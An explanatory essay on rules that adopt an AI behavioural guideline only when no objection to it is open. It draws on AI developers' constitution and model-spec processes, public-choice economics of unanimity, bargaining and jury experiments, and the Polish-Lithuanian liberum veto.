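# Adopting AI behavioural rules only when no challenge is open, and how such a gate can be obstructed

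## What it means to adopt an AI rule only when no challenge is open

An AI behavioural rule is a written statement of how an AI system should act, such as which requests to refuse, what to tell a user who describes a symptom, or whose instructions to follow when two people want different things. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish long documents of these rules and train their models to follow them. The companies also revise the rules, so they need a way to decide whether each new rule is ready.

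A developer can let people object to a proposed AI rule before adopting it. A challenge is a recorded objection to a proposed rule, and it is open from when someone files it until the challenger withdraws it or someone else closes it. A challenge gate is any requirement about challenges that a proposed rule must meet before adoption. The strictest is the zero-open-challenge gate, which lets the developer adopt a rule only while no challenge to it is open.

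### A rule about ibuprofen

In an invented example, a developer's model is asked how much ibuprofen an adult can take. It gives no figure and refers the user to a pharmacist. This is the status quo, the rule (or absence of a rule) that stays in force while a proposal is pending. A drafting team proposes that the model should instead give the dose range on the packet and explain when to see a doctor. The team publishes the draft and invites challenges.

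Three challenges arrive. A children's pharmacist points out that the draft has no step for finding out who will take the medicine, so a parent asking about a four-year-old could get the adult dose range. A patients' group writes that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease even at the doses on the packet. A company that sells video consultations with doctors files the last challenge, arguing that the change is premature and needs more study.

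The team adds a question about age and another about kidney disease. The pharmacist and the patients' group read the new text and withdraw their challenges, which closes them. Both challenges clearly improved the draft. The team also sends the video company its evidence and asks which further study would settle the matter. The company names none and does not withdraw. The draft now cannot be adopted until someone with the power to close that challenge does so. If only the challenger has that power, the company, which sells consultations, decides whether the model may answer a question about ibuprofen.

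Throughput is the share of sound proposed rules that a developer ends up adopting, and the time each one takes. A gate that improves every draft but releases none has zero throughput. Obstruction means filing a challenge, or keeping one open, to delay or block a rule, whatever the challenge's merit. The video company's conduct looks like obstruction, but an honest and cautious doctor could have filed a challenge with the same wording, which is a large part of why obstruction is hard to police.

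Capture is control by a narrow interest over which rules a developer adopts or what those rules contain. The company may want to change the rule rather than block it. It could offer to withdraw its challenge if the team adds a line sending users to a paid video consultation, and a team in a hurry might agree. The developer can also cause capture if it appoints the person who closes challenges and that person closes any that are inconvenient.

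### How developers adopt rules now

Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines an AI constitution, at a minimum, as a description of an AI system's intended values and behaviour. Carlsmith helped to write Anthropic's constitution and was speaking in a personal capacity. A developer can give the model such a document as instructions, but Carlsmith thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data. Adopting a rule therefore changes what the developer trains for, and the behaviour does not follow automatically.

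Anthropic published its current document for Claude, *Claude's Constitution*, on 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors and thank outside reviewers for feedback. They call the document the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. They expect it to change in important ways, and say that Anthropic intends to revise it as its understanding improves. The company decides whether to revise it. A commentary, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, proposes a modest limit on that discretion. Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, one of the two lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and would say publicly if it overrode either, but nobody could hold up a change. The commentary expressly rejects a hurdle like the US Constitution's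 requirement that three quarters of the states ratify an amendment.

OpenAI has written more about its procedure. Its Model Spec, which dates from 2024, combines a few hard rules that neither users nor application developers can override with a larger set of defaults that they can. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed wording. The company reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. It does not explain what happens when consensus fails, or whether one unpersuaded department can stop an update. An informal veto may well exist inside the company, with no public record of who used it.

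On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a response to models taking more consequential actions in situations their instructions do not cover. The division of powers did not change. According to the company's account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both.

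Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked people where they disagree with the balance in the new text. The company also lists among its sources feedback forms, published criticism and "collective alignment", its programme for gathering the public's views on model behaviour, and it credits public feedback with many changes since the first version. Outsiders can therefore influence the next draft, but OpenAI describes no duty to answer them and no way for them to delay an update.

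In October, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which concerns the unintended consequences of a model's actions, from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level, which users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the change by comparing the two versions and regretted it, but also reported a Claude model's opinion that it changed little in practice. This criticism appeared on 3 November, five days after the new Spec. With a gate in place, someone could have filed it against the draft, and OpenAI would have had to deal with it before adopting the change.

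Microsoft came somewhat closer by inviting comments while its text was still a draft. On 14 September 2026 it opened a public consultation, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for its own models. The draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

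No major developer appears to hold an AI rule back until every challenge to it is closed, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have not announced such a policy. Researchers have tried something similar in an experiment that gave each of six AI models a veto, and a few small open projects ask for consensus among contributors. For example, AEGIS Initiative's *Amendments* (2026), which governs changes to one such project's constitution, requires at least 30 days of public comment on a substantive change, an analysis of its effects on existing users, and then the consensus of maintainers and community contributors. The project's second version, with three new articles, came out ten days after its first, so a 30-day comment period cannot have run between them.

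### The five choices that define a gate

Two gates that both require "no open challenges" can behave in opposite ways, because the phrase leaves five things for the designer to settle.

1. Who has standing, that is, the right to file a challenge? If only the developer's staff have it, the kidney patients' group never gets a hearing. If everyone has it, so do the video company, the developer's competitors and anybody willing to open a thousand accounts.

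2. What makes a challenge valid? A validity test sets the conditions a challenge must meet to count. OpenAI's own drafting standard suggests one. The company wants rules precise enough that a reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer which another reader will recognise as inside or outside the lines. A gate could likewise require the challenger to supply a prompt for which the draft rule produces a bad answer. The pharmacist could do that in a minute, and "premature" would fail.

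3. Who closes a challenge? It could be the challenger, the drafters, an outside referee or a vote. Drafters who can close challenges to their own text have little reason to take them seriously. Challengers who alone can close theirs need never be satisfied.

4. What does filing cost? The price may be nothing, or some hours spent gathering evidence, or a deposit that the challenger forfeits if the challenge fails. Free filing invites floods. A high price tends to drive away the patients' group before it drives away the company.

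5. What happens when time runs out? The draft could lapse, take effect, go to a higher body, or take effect with a mark showing that it is contested. With no time limit at all, the status quo wins for as long as one challenger holds out.

Whether a single challenger can veto a rule depends on who can close a challenge and whether challenges have a time limit. If only the challenger can close a challenge and there is no deadline, anyone with standing to bring one can block the rule indefinitely. A validity test would only limit the grounds on which they could do so.

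The validity test can also exclude serious challenges. Askell and Carlsmith's team worry about a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They fear that a model trained to follow it even where it does not serve the person might generalise, and come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. That would be a serious challenge to a draft rule, but no single prompt demonstrates it, because the damage would be spread thinly over everything else the model does. A test strict enough to exclude the video company could exclude this as well. Gates suit rules better than broad values for the same reason. OpenAI's "care" is hard to fault with a specific case, and Anthropic says that it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules.

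### The case for a gate

The drafters expect mistakes. Askell and colleagues write that their document will probably prove unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places, and OpenAI lists confusions and edge cases reported by the public as a regular cause of revision. Both companies can already collect such reports. A gate would oblige them to deal with the reports before adoption, when a correction requires editing a draft rather than another round of training.

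The gate also helps people whom a vote would pass over. Most people who ask about ibuprofen have healthy kidneys, so a rule that serves them well would easily win a majority. With the gate, the patients' group can hold up that rule with one well-founded challenge. The video company exploits this same feature, so removing it to stop the company would also remove the patients' protection.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, credits Anthropic with unusual seriousness but questions the legitimacy of its deciding the rules for a system that people use in dozens of countries. Abiri argues that publishing the text makes the company's intentions transparent but does not make the people who wrote it accountable to those the rules affect. Abiri's best evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative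 sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result had "roughly 50% overlap" with Anthropic's own constitution and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. According to Abiri, the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

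The experiment is good evidence that outsiders would write different rules, and that using their rules need not make a model worse. It is weaker support for a gate, because the thousand participants were a sample of the population, whereas challengers select themselves, and those with money at stake or time to spare will file most. Abiri asks for democratic authorisation through public institutions, which a lone challenger's power to block does not provide. A gate can serve a narrower purpose by requiring the company to reply to a person affected by a rule who challenges it.

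It is also not obvious who could require such a gate. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warn that US regulation of what these documents contain runs into the First Amendment's protection of speech. A law about procedure might be treated differently. A company that imposes a gate on itself avoids this problem, but it can also abolish the gate. Abiri's remark that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient applies to voluntary gates too. Such a gate would also apply only to the models its underlying document covers. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones.

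### What waiting costs

While the ibuprofen draft is pending, the model keeps getting questions and refusing them, and some of the people it refuses will guess at the answers. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and treat excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm. Microsoft reasoned similarly about its code, citing recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents as a sign that the industry cannot wait, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026).

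A rough calculation helps here. Let b be the daily benefit of the new rule over the status quo if the rule is sound. Let p be the chance that it contains a serious defect, and H the harm that the defect would do before the developer noticed and corrected it. Waiting T more days, supposing that the wait is certain to expose any defect, is worthwhile only if

pH > (1 − p)bT.

If, for illustration, p is one in ten and H equals a hundred days of benefit, the developer should wait at most about eleven days. Whatever the real figures, p falls as reviewers examine a draft and close challenges, while b stays the same. The last open challenge therefore tends to delay a rule when further waiting is least useful, unless that challenge is about the defect itself.

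AI rules also go out of date quickly. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, and training can still lag behind the text. If a challenge stayed open for half a year, the written rules would fall behind the models they describe. A new capability may not have any rule yet. OpenAI had to add sections for autonomous agents and for users under 18, and a gate would have applied to those additions just as it would to the removal of a safeguard.

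Because of that symmetry, H is the term that needs the most attention. If a bad rule about ibuprofen causes trouble, the developer can withdraw it within days, although undoing the training takes longer. A change that relaxes a hard rule against helping with weapons could do harm that no later version can repair, so a long wait may do little harm by comparison.

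## Why one open challenge can stop a rule: theory and laboratory evidence

Under a zero-open-challenge gate, the wait depends on how many people have standing to file a challenge, how readily they file, and what they can gain by refusing to withdraw. Nobody sets its length by weighing the harm from a defect against the harm from delay, as a developer free to choose would. Economists have studied a similar rule, unanimity, since the 1890s, and much of what they found applies to this gate.

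### Two costs that pull against each other

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve the package only if everyone agreed. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, explains that Wicksell wanted taxation to be as fair as a purchase, with nobody paying more for a public service than it was worth to them. If a project brings more benefit than it costs, some way of sharing the cost must leave everyone better off, so everyone could in principle agree to it. Wicksell treated failure to find such a split as the only possible proof that the project was not worthwhile. If the same held for AI rules, a challenge that nobody could settle would show that the draft was unsound, and the gate would never stop a good rule.

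Wicksell did not rely heavily on this inference. According to Thomas, he counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the threats to just taxation, and accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable substitute for full unanimity. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) explains that he settled for large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths, because one refusal can block what nearly everyone wants and a veto invites blackmail. Filoso also raises a problem that large majorities do not solve. Wicksell thought consent was just only if people started from a fair distribution of wealth, but those who would lose from a redistribution will never consent to it. Unanimity favours whoever benefits from the status quo, as the video company does in the ibuprofen example.

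*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) describes two schools of public economics that grew out of this proposal, one led by Richard Musgrave and the other by James Buchanan. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned the worry about blackmail into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they picture a person choosing a decision rule for a group of N people, which sets how many of them must agree before the group acts. The person must choose before knowing which decisions will come up or which side of them he or she will be on.

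This person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses from decisions that other people take against the person's interest. They fall as the required number rises, and reach zero when all N must agree, because then the person can refuse anything harmful. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required number, slowly at first and very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one with the lowest total of the two. Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a simple majority among the many possible rules.

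Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* shows how much depends on the rising curve. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity. The case against a one-person veto therefore rests entirely on the time and effort of bargaining, and someone who expects challengers of AI rules to be few and reasonable can want a strict gate without contradicting the theory.

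The best voting threshold also depends on what is being decided. When a decision could take away something people cannot do without, external costs stay high until almost everyone must agree, so a near-unanimous rule is worth the delays. Buchanan and Tullock have property rights in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a hard rule about weapons. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules. As the theory predicts, groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decisions were expensive to reach and the harm others could impose was small.

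Under a challenge gate, unlike a unanimity vote, silence counts as consent. Agreement therefore gets harder as more people are willing to file a challenge, and those people may be a tiny fraction of everyone with standing. How difficult it is to file can affect the outcome as much as the adoption rule itself.

### How often no challenge is open

When many people can file challenges, most drafts may be blocked even if each person rarely objects. As an invented example, suppose 100 people have standing, and each independently challenges a given draft with probability 2%. The chance that nobody files is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 34 people, the chance would be about 50%. To keep it at 50% with 1,000 people, each person could challenge no more than about one draft in 1,400.

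This result depends heavily on people filing independently. If a defect is obvious, many people will challenge the same draft and leave the others alone. In the extreme case, all hundred object to the same 2% of drafts, and the other 98% go unchallenged. Coordination can also spread challenges more widely. If the hundred people divided the drafts among themselves, they could put two challenges on every draft, with each person still filing against only 2%.

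A challenged draft can still be adopted, because challenges close, but a zero-open-challenge gate requires a moment when none is open. If challenges arrive at random at an average rate of L per week, and each stays open for s weeks on average, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events, with mean Ls. The share of time with no open challenge is therefore e^(−Ls).

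The average length of a blocked stretch, an unbroken period with at least one challenge open, follows from this. Clear spells and blocked stretches alternate. A clear spell lasts until the next filing, so 1/L on average. Call the average blocked stretch B. The share of time that is clear must be

(1/L) / (1/L + B) = e^(−Ls),

which gives

B = (e^(Ls) − 1)/L.

The results below are for challenges that stay open for one week on average. The last column shows how long the remaining challenges would take to close if filing stopped on a fixed date.

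| Filings per week | Share of time with none open | Average blocked stretch | Average wait after a filing deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.7 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| 3 | 5% | 6.4 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 6 | 0.25% | 67 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 42 years | 2.9 weeks |

Going from three challenges a week to six doubles the work of answering them and makes the blocked stretch more than ten times as long. At six a week, closing each challenge in half a week rather than a week cuts the blocked stretch from 67 weeks to about three. Honest reviewers who file at random can keep a rule waiting for more than a year, even if the developer closes every challenge promptly.

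The formula assumes that filings are independent of one another and of how many challenges are already open, and that the rule is adopted as soon as no challenge is open. It also assumes there are enough people to work on all the open challenges at once, so that a new filing does not slow down the others. If the staff can close only a fixed number of challenges each week and filings exceed that number, the backlog grows without limit. The same problem occurs in a simulated AI constitution flooded with false challenges.

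An obstructor would file each challenge just before the previous one closes. At one challenge a week, this keeps the gate shut permanently, whereas random filing at the same rate leaves it clear more than a third of the time. Two people taking turns could do this by filing 26 challenges each a year. Rules against repeat filing by one person would not catch them, and neither would a validity test, as long as each challenge named a real defect, even a trivial one.

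A filing deadline removes most of the delay, as the last column shows. That column also assumes that an old challenge is as likely to close on a given day as a new one. After the deadline, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of open challenges, and is roughly s(ln(Ls) + 0.58) once Ls is above about two. With enough staff, even a last-minute rush that left a hundred challenges open would clear in about five weeks. However, the deadline helps little if every amendment to the draft reopens filing, because a developer that takes challenges seriously will amend the draft.

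If only the challenger can close a challenge, none of this arithmetic helps, because a single filing before the deadline is enough to stop the rule. How long the challenger holds out depends on bargaining.

### Holding out for better terms

A challenger who could accept the draft may still gain by refusing to withdraw the challenge. Buchanan and Tullock explain why in their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*. When everyone must consent, each person's consent is worth the whole benefit of the agreement, because there is no agreement without it. Each person therefore has a reason to hide how much they want the agreement and to ask for a large share of the benefit. The earlier chapter adds that this rewards people for being stubborn and seeming unreasonable.

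Suppose adopting a rule is worth 100 units to a developer and four challenges remain open. Each challenger would withdraw if the developer gave up 10 units, but asks for 30. The developer would still gain by meeting up to three of these demands, but all four total 120, so there is no deal, although everyone would have been better off with one at 10 each. With AI rules, the concession is more likely to be a change of wording, such as an exception for one industry's products, than money. A developer that makes four such concessions may end up with a text that none of the challengers would have written and that serves its users worse than the draft did.

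Settling in sequence makes the problem worse, because every challenger would like to settle last. By then the developer has already paid for the other withdrawals and has the most to lose if negotiations break down.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that holdouts have less power when others can take their place. They report that some American towns used a "20 per cent protest rule", which let the owners of a fifth of the nearby property block an exception to the zoning plan. One stubborn owner could not block it alone, and had a reason to accept fair compensation because the neighbours might accept theirs first. An AI developer could copy this by requiring several independent challengers before a challenge blocks a draft. But that would stop a lone patients' group from blocking a draft as well as a lone video company, and the company can probably recruit allies more easily.

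### The war of attrition

When a single challenger and the developer each wait for the other to give way, game theorists call the contest a war of attrition. The challenger gives way by withdrawing the challenge, and the developer by accepting the challenger's wording. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in the 1970s for contests between animals, and political scientists have since applied it to the filibuster in the US Senate. The challenger's payoff from winning exceeds its payoff from giving way by V_c, and the developer's by V_d. Each week of delay reduces the challenger's payoff by k_c and the developer's by k_d.

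In the standard equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing, each gives way at a constant random rate. The rate has to leave the opponent indifferent between waiting and conceding. For the challenger, waiting a little longer costs k_c per week and wins V_c if the developer happens to concede. These balance when

developer's concession rate = k_c / V_c,

and by the same reasoning

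challenger's concession rate = k_d / V_d.

If winning is worth 10 units to both sides and they each lose 1 unit per week of delay, each side concedes at a rate of 10% a week. The contest lasts five weeks on average, so the two sides together lose an average of 10 units, the full value of winning.

These formulas imply that the side with the lower cost of delay is more likely to lose, which few people would expect. If the challenger's cost of delay falls to a tenth of a unit, the developer concedes at 1% a week while the challenger still concedes at 10%, so the challenger loses ten times out of eleven. This result depends on both sides being certain that the opponent is a calculating type who will eventually give way. There are also other equilibria, in which one side never concedes and the other therefore concedes at once.

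The prediction changes if each side sees even a 1% chance that the other will never yield. With the same costs, the developer now gives way at the very start about 98% of the time. The challenger will wait a long time for a slight chance of success, so the developer would need years to convince it that no concession was coming. The developer would be convinced of the challenger's resolve within a year, and if it foresees this, it has no reason to start holding out.

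If a challenger loses nothing by delay, withdrawing is never better for it than waiting a little longer. A developer that knows this, and loses something each week, concedes immediately. The video company is in an even stronger position because it earns money from the delay. It will withdraw only for a concession worth more than what it earns from the status quo, and there may be no such concession that the developer could decently offer.

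The length of disputes is therefore a poor measure of obstruction. Long standoffs are a sign that delay hurts both sides. When delay hurts only the developer, settlements may be quick and delays short, but the developer may also soften drafts in advance or never publish them. An observer who measured only the time to adoption would mistake nearly complete capture for a healthy process.

### Delay in the laboratory

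Whether people hold out in this way needs testing, because someone with a veto might instead accept a mediocre offer to avoid being the one who sinks the deal. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three had £20 to divide. Each member proposed a split, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer then picked one proposal at random to count. If it failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half of the students played under majority rule, where two votes passed a proposal, and half under unanimity. Each student played 15 times with changing partners and was paid according to one of the 15 results.

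In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap arose because unanimity requires satisfying three people rather than two, but the students were also harder to please under unanimity. In theory, a player should accept anything above about 30% of the money, the value of going on to another round. Students rejected offers at that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. They accepted about nine in ten more generous offers under either rule.

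As an explanation, Miller and Vanberg suggest that under majority rule, a player who refuses risks being left out of the next proposal. In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave everyone at least 30%. The veto protected players, as Buchanan and Tullock said it would, so they could refuse without risking being left out.

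Students seem to have gained almost nothing by refusing. In the 22 cases where a student under unanimity voted against a proposal that then counted, the rejected offer averaged 28% of £20, or £5.60, and the next offer to that student averaged 32% of the remaining £18, or £5.76. The students gained about 16 pence each, while the group lost £2. The sample is small, and it is quite possible that these students would have held out less with more practice.

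The experiment probably understates what an obstructor would do, because delay hurt everyone in the group equally. Miller and Vanberg describe earlier experiments that are closer to the video company's position. Fréchette and colleagues studied groups of three and found that first proposals failed more often when the money stayed the same after a failed vote than when it halved. When Kagel and colleagues gave only one of three players a veto, that player obtained a larger share and the groups took longer to agree.

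*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that unanimity added delay in both small and large groups, but the added delay was not greater in the large ones. Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity to add more time and effort in larger groups. Proposals did fail more often in larger groups, under both majority rule and unanimity. These results come from laboratory groups, so they may tell us little about a public consultation with thousands of participants.

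*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports an experiment in which players could talk before anyone made a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with a worse outcome for the group. Players talked for longer under a unanimity rule. Requiring the developer to discuss each challenge with its author could cause similar delays, even if every author is reasonable.

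Delay can also be worthwhile. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* distinguishes unjustified delay from unjustified agreement, which means settling now when the amount to be divided will probably grow enough to justify waiting. According to the paper, earlier theoretical work by Eraslan and Merlo showed that groups using majority rule are prone to agree too soon, because a majority can divide what is available now and ignore everyone else. A first draft of an AI rule is often likely to improve enough to justify waiting, but a majority that it already serves well has little reason to wait for a version that also serves the kidney patients.

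### Does unanimity prevent mistakes?

The second argument for letting one person stop a rule, after protection, is that a rule that has satisfied everybody is less likely to contain an error. The most thorough tests of this argument concern juries. A jury that must be unanimous to convict works rather like a gate that requires zero open challenges. Convicting is like adopting a rule, a vote to acquit is like an open challenge, and convicting an innocent defendant is like adopting a defective rule.

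Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that unanimity can make this error more likely. Their reasoning also applies to six reviewers judging a draft that is equally likely to be sound or defective. Each reviewer gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and all want to adopt the draft if it is more likely sound than not. If every reviewer whose clue points to a defect files a challenge, the group adopts fewer than one in a thousand defective drafts, because all six clues would have to be wrong.

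But a reviewer with a bad clue may still stay silent. A challenge changes the outcome only if the other five reviewers file nothing. If those five filed nothing because their clues were good, the draft is about 97% likely to be sound, and the reviewer's own clue is probably mistaken. But if every reviewer stayed silent for this reason, silence would carry no information, and it would make sense to challenge again. In equilibrium, reviewers with bad clues stay silent about 65% of the time.

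| Six reviewers, clues 70% accurate | Defective drafts adopted | Sound drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One challenge blocks, everyone reports honestly | 0.07% | 88% |
| One challenge blocks, reviewers reason strategically | 19% | 48% |
| Four of six must approve, everyone reports honestly | 7% | 26% |

When reviewers act strategically, the strict gate does worse than a vote on both counts. Increasing the number of reviewers from three to six would raise the share of defective drafts it adopts from 14% to 19%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer similarly found that the probability of a jury convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the number of jurors.

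Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people reason in this roundabout way by putting groups of three or six in an equivalent situation. They varied whether conviction took a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could confer before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

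The group verdicts, however, contradicted Feddersen and Pesendorfer. The working-paper version of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. It reconciles the two findings with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Such mistakes can reduce convictions under unanimity because a single juror who votes to acquit by mistake is enough to prevent one. A strict gate might stop defective rules for a similar reason, that someone in any large group will object to almost anything, but this would obstruct sound rules just as much.

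The theory also assumes that jurors vote without having talked. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), dropped this assumption and also allowed for mistrials, where a divided jury leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal. Under either change, Coughlan found general conditions in which jurors do best by voting sincerely, and unanimity then produced fewer errors than any other voting rule. Talking helps because jurors who want the same outcome have good reason to share what they know, and then they don't need to guess what the others' votes imply.

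This is the best theoretical support for a strict gate, and it suggests that reviewers should see one another's evidence before the gate applies. But Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". The order of voting may also matter. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, theory predicts the same perverse effect whether jurors vote at the same time or one after another, but people in the laboratory behaved quite differently in the two cases. A public list of challenges resembles voting one after another, since late reviewers can see who has already filed.

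Coughlan's defence is weaker for AI rules than for juries, because it works most easily when people share a goal and differ only in what they know. The pharmacist and the drafting team in the ibuprofen example share a goal, but the video company has a different one, and conversation gives it no reason to reveal that its challenge is about revenue.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose a voting rule that keeps the veto but avoids most of the errors. Each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and the group adopts a proposal if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. Under plain unanimity, a person with a mild doubt and a person facing serious harm can both object only by blocking the proposal. With a separate veto, the doubter can vote no without blocking it, and that vote still adds information to the majority count. The six reviewers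 in the example have doubts but nothing personal at stake, so none of them would need the veto. With four yes votes required, the error rates would be those in the last row of the table.

A developer could do something similar by recording and counting doubts about a draft separately from the challenges that block it. The kidney patients and the video company would both keep their vetoes. A mild doubt is of no use to the company, so the developer would still have to bargain with it or find someone else to close its challenge.

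## The Polish-Lithuanian parliament: one member's veto

From the middle of the seventeenth century until 1791, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and void every law it had agreed on. Historians call this right the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto". It was the harshest kind of gate that requires no open challenges, because any deputy could raise a challenge on any grounds, and in practice only that deputy could close it.

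Poland and Lithuania merged in 1569 into a Commonwealth whose nobles elected the king. Its parliament, the Sejm, consisted of the king, a Senate of bishops and high officials, and a Chamber of Deputies that grew from 170 members to about 236 over two centuries. New taxes and nearly all new laws needed parliament's consent. When a session failed, local assemblies could still make rules for their own districts, but nobody could legislate for the whole country.

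### How one challenge could void a whole session

Local assemblies of nobles elected the deputies and gave them instructions, which Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, describes as binding in the eighteenth century. An assembly could give its deputies full powers, or allow them to accept the king's proposals only on stated conditions. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?*, a critical review of a book on the veto, finds that earlier instructions left deputies more freedom. Most told deputies only to try to obtain something, and set strict limits mainly on taxes. Some, however, forbade deputies to take up any other business until parliament met a particular demand, as one assembly did in 1625 over the settlement of some tax receipts.

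Nobles made up about a tenth of the population and regarded one another as equals, whatever their wealth. Overruling the deputies of even one district would have placed that district's nobles below the rest, so parliament sought unanimous agreement.

The king assented to all of a session's laws together at the end, so a session that ended early produced none. A deputy who stopped a session therefore undid everything it had agreed on, including any laws he supported.

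For a long time these principles did not give one person a veto. According to Lewandowska-Malec, parliament could put a disputed matter on a list for the next session, seek a compromise, or pass a law that applied only in the districts whose deputies accepted it. Deputies took little notice when others threatened to leave, even if a whole province's delegation did so. Historians disagree about whether the early parliament also took majority votes, and Lewandowska-Malec argues that it did not. Either way, it could usually adopt measures that were ready without satisfying every challenger.

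### How the practice hardened

Early in 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from the Lithuanian district of Upita, objected to extending a session beyond its legal limit of about six weeks. He had the right to object because a law of 1633 banned extensions, although the chamber had often agreed to them anyway. He then left and did not come back. The marshal, the deputy who chaired the chamber, accepted the objection, and the session failed.

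In Lewandowska-Malec's view, the marshal was wrong to honour the challenge after Siciński had left. If Siciński had stayed, the other deputies would probably have negotiated with him until he withdrew his challenge, as they had with earlier objectors. An AI developer could avoid this problem by closing any challenge whose author stops answering questions about it.

Siciński had a local grievance because the nobles of his district had lost a lawsuit to a magnate, one of the great landowners who dominated Lithuanian politics. His obstruction may well have helped his district. Parliament could not overturn the judgment, but its next session banned variations in Lithuanian taxes and agreed to consider the district's complaint about its own taxes.

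Over the next few sessions the chamber still sometimes overruled a lone objector. In 1666 it made the marshal suspend all business whenever a deputy objected. Only that deputy could restart it, and the session's six weeks kept running in the meantime. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kiev, broke up a session before its time was over. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected a marshal.

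Parliament tried to test whether challenges were valid. It distinguished those that defended the law from those that served a private interest, accepted challenges only at joint sittings with the king and Senate, and refused any that arrived after a session had ended. According to Lewandowska-Malec, none of this worked, because nobles saw the veto as part of their freedom of speech. The distinction between law and private interest was also a weak test, since Siciński could cite the law of 1633 whatever his real motive was.

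### The record

The parliament held about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures to the veto. The failure rate rose steeply over the period.

| Period | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1573–1651 | The great majority of sessions passed laws |
| John III Sobieski, 1674–1696 | The veto ended about half of the sessions |
| Augustus II, 1697–1733 | 8 of 18 sessions passed laws |
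| Augustus III, 1734–1763 | 1 of 14 sessions passed laws |

The last row counts the sessions that Perłakowski describes, of which only the 1736 session succeeded. The row for Augustus II is less certain. Perłakowski names seven successes, one of which was a special council rather than an ordinary session. He also counts the 1718 session as a success, although he writes elsewhere that Russia almost certainly had it broken up. The deputies postponed that session and kept the laws they had already passed, so historians can reasonably count it as a success or a failure.

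The number of sessions ended by the veto itself is also uncertain. Jędruch counts 28 sessions cut short between 1697 and 1763. If the veto ended all of them, his total of 32 would leave only four for the years before 1697, too few if half of Sobieski's sessions ended that way. Some of the 28 probably failed for other reasons.

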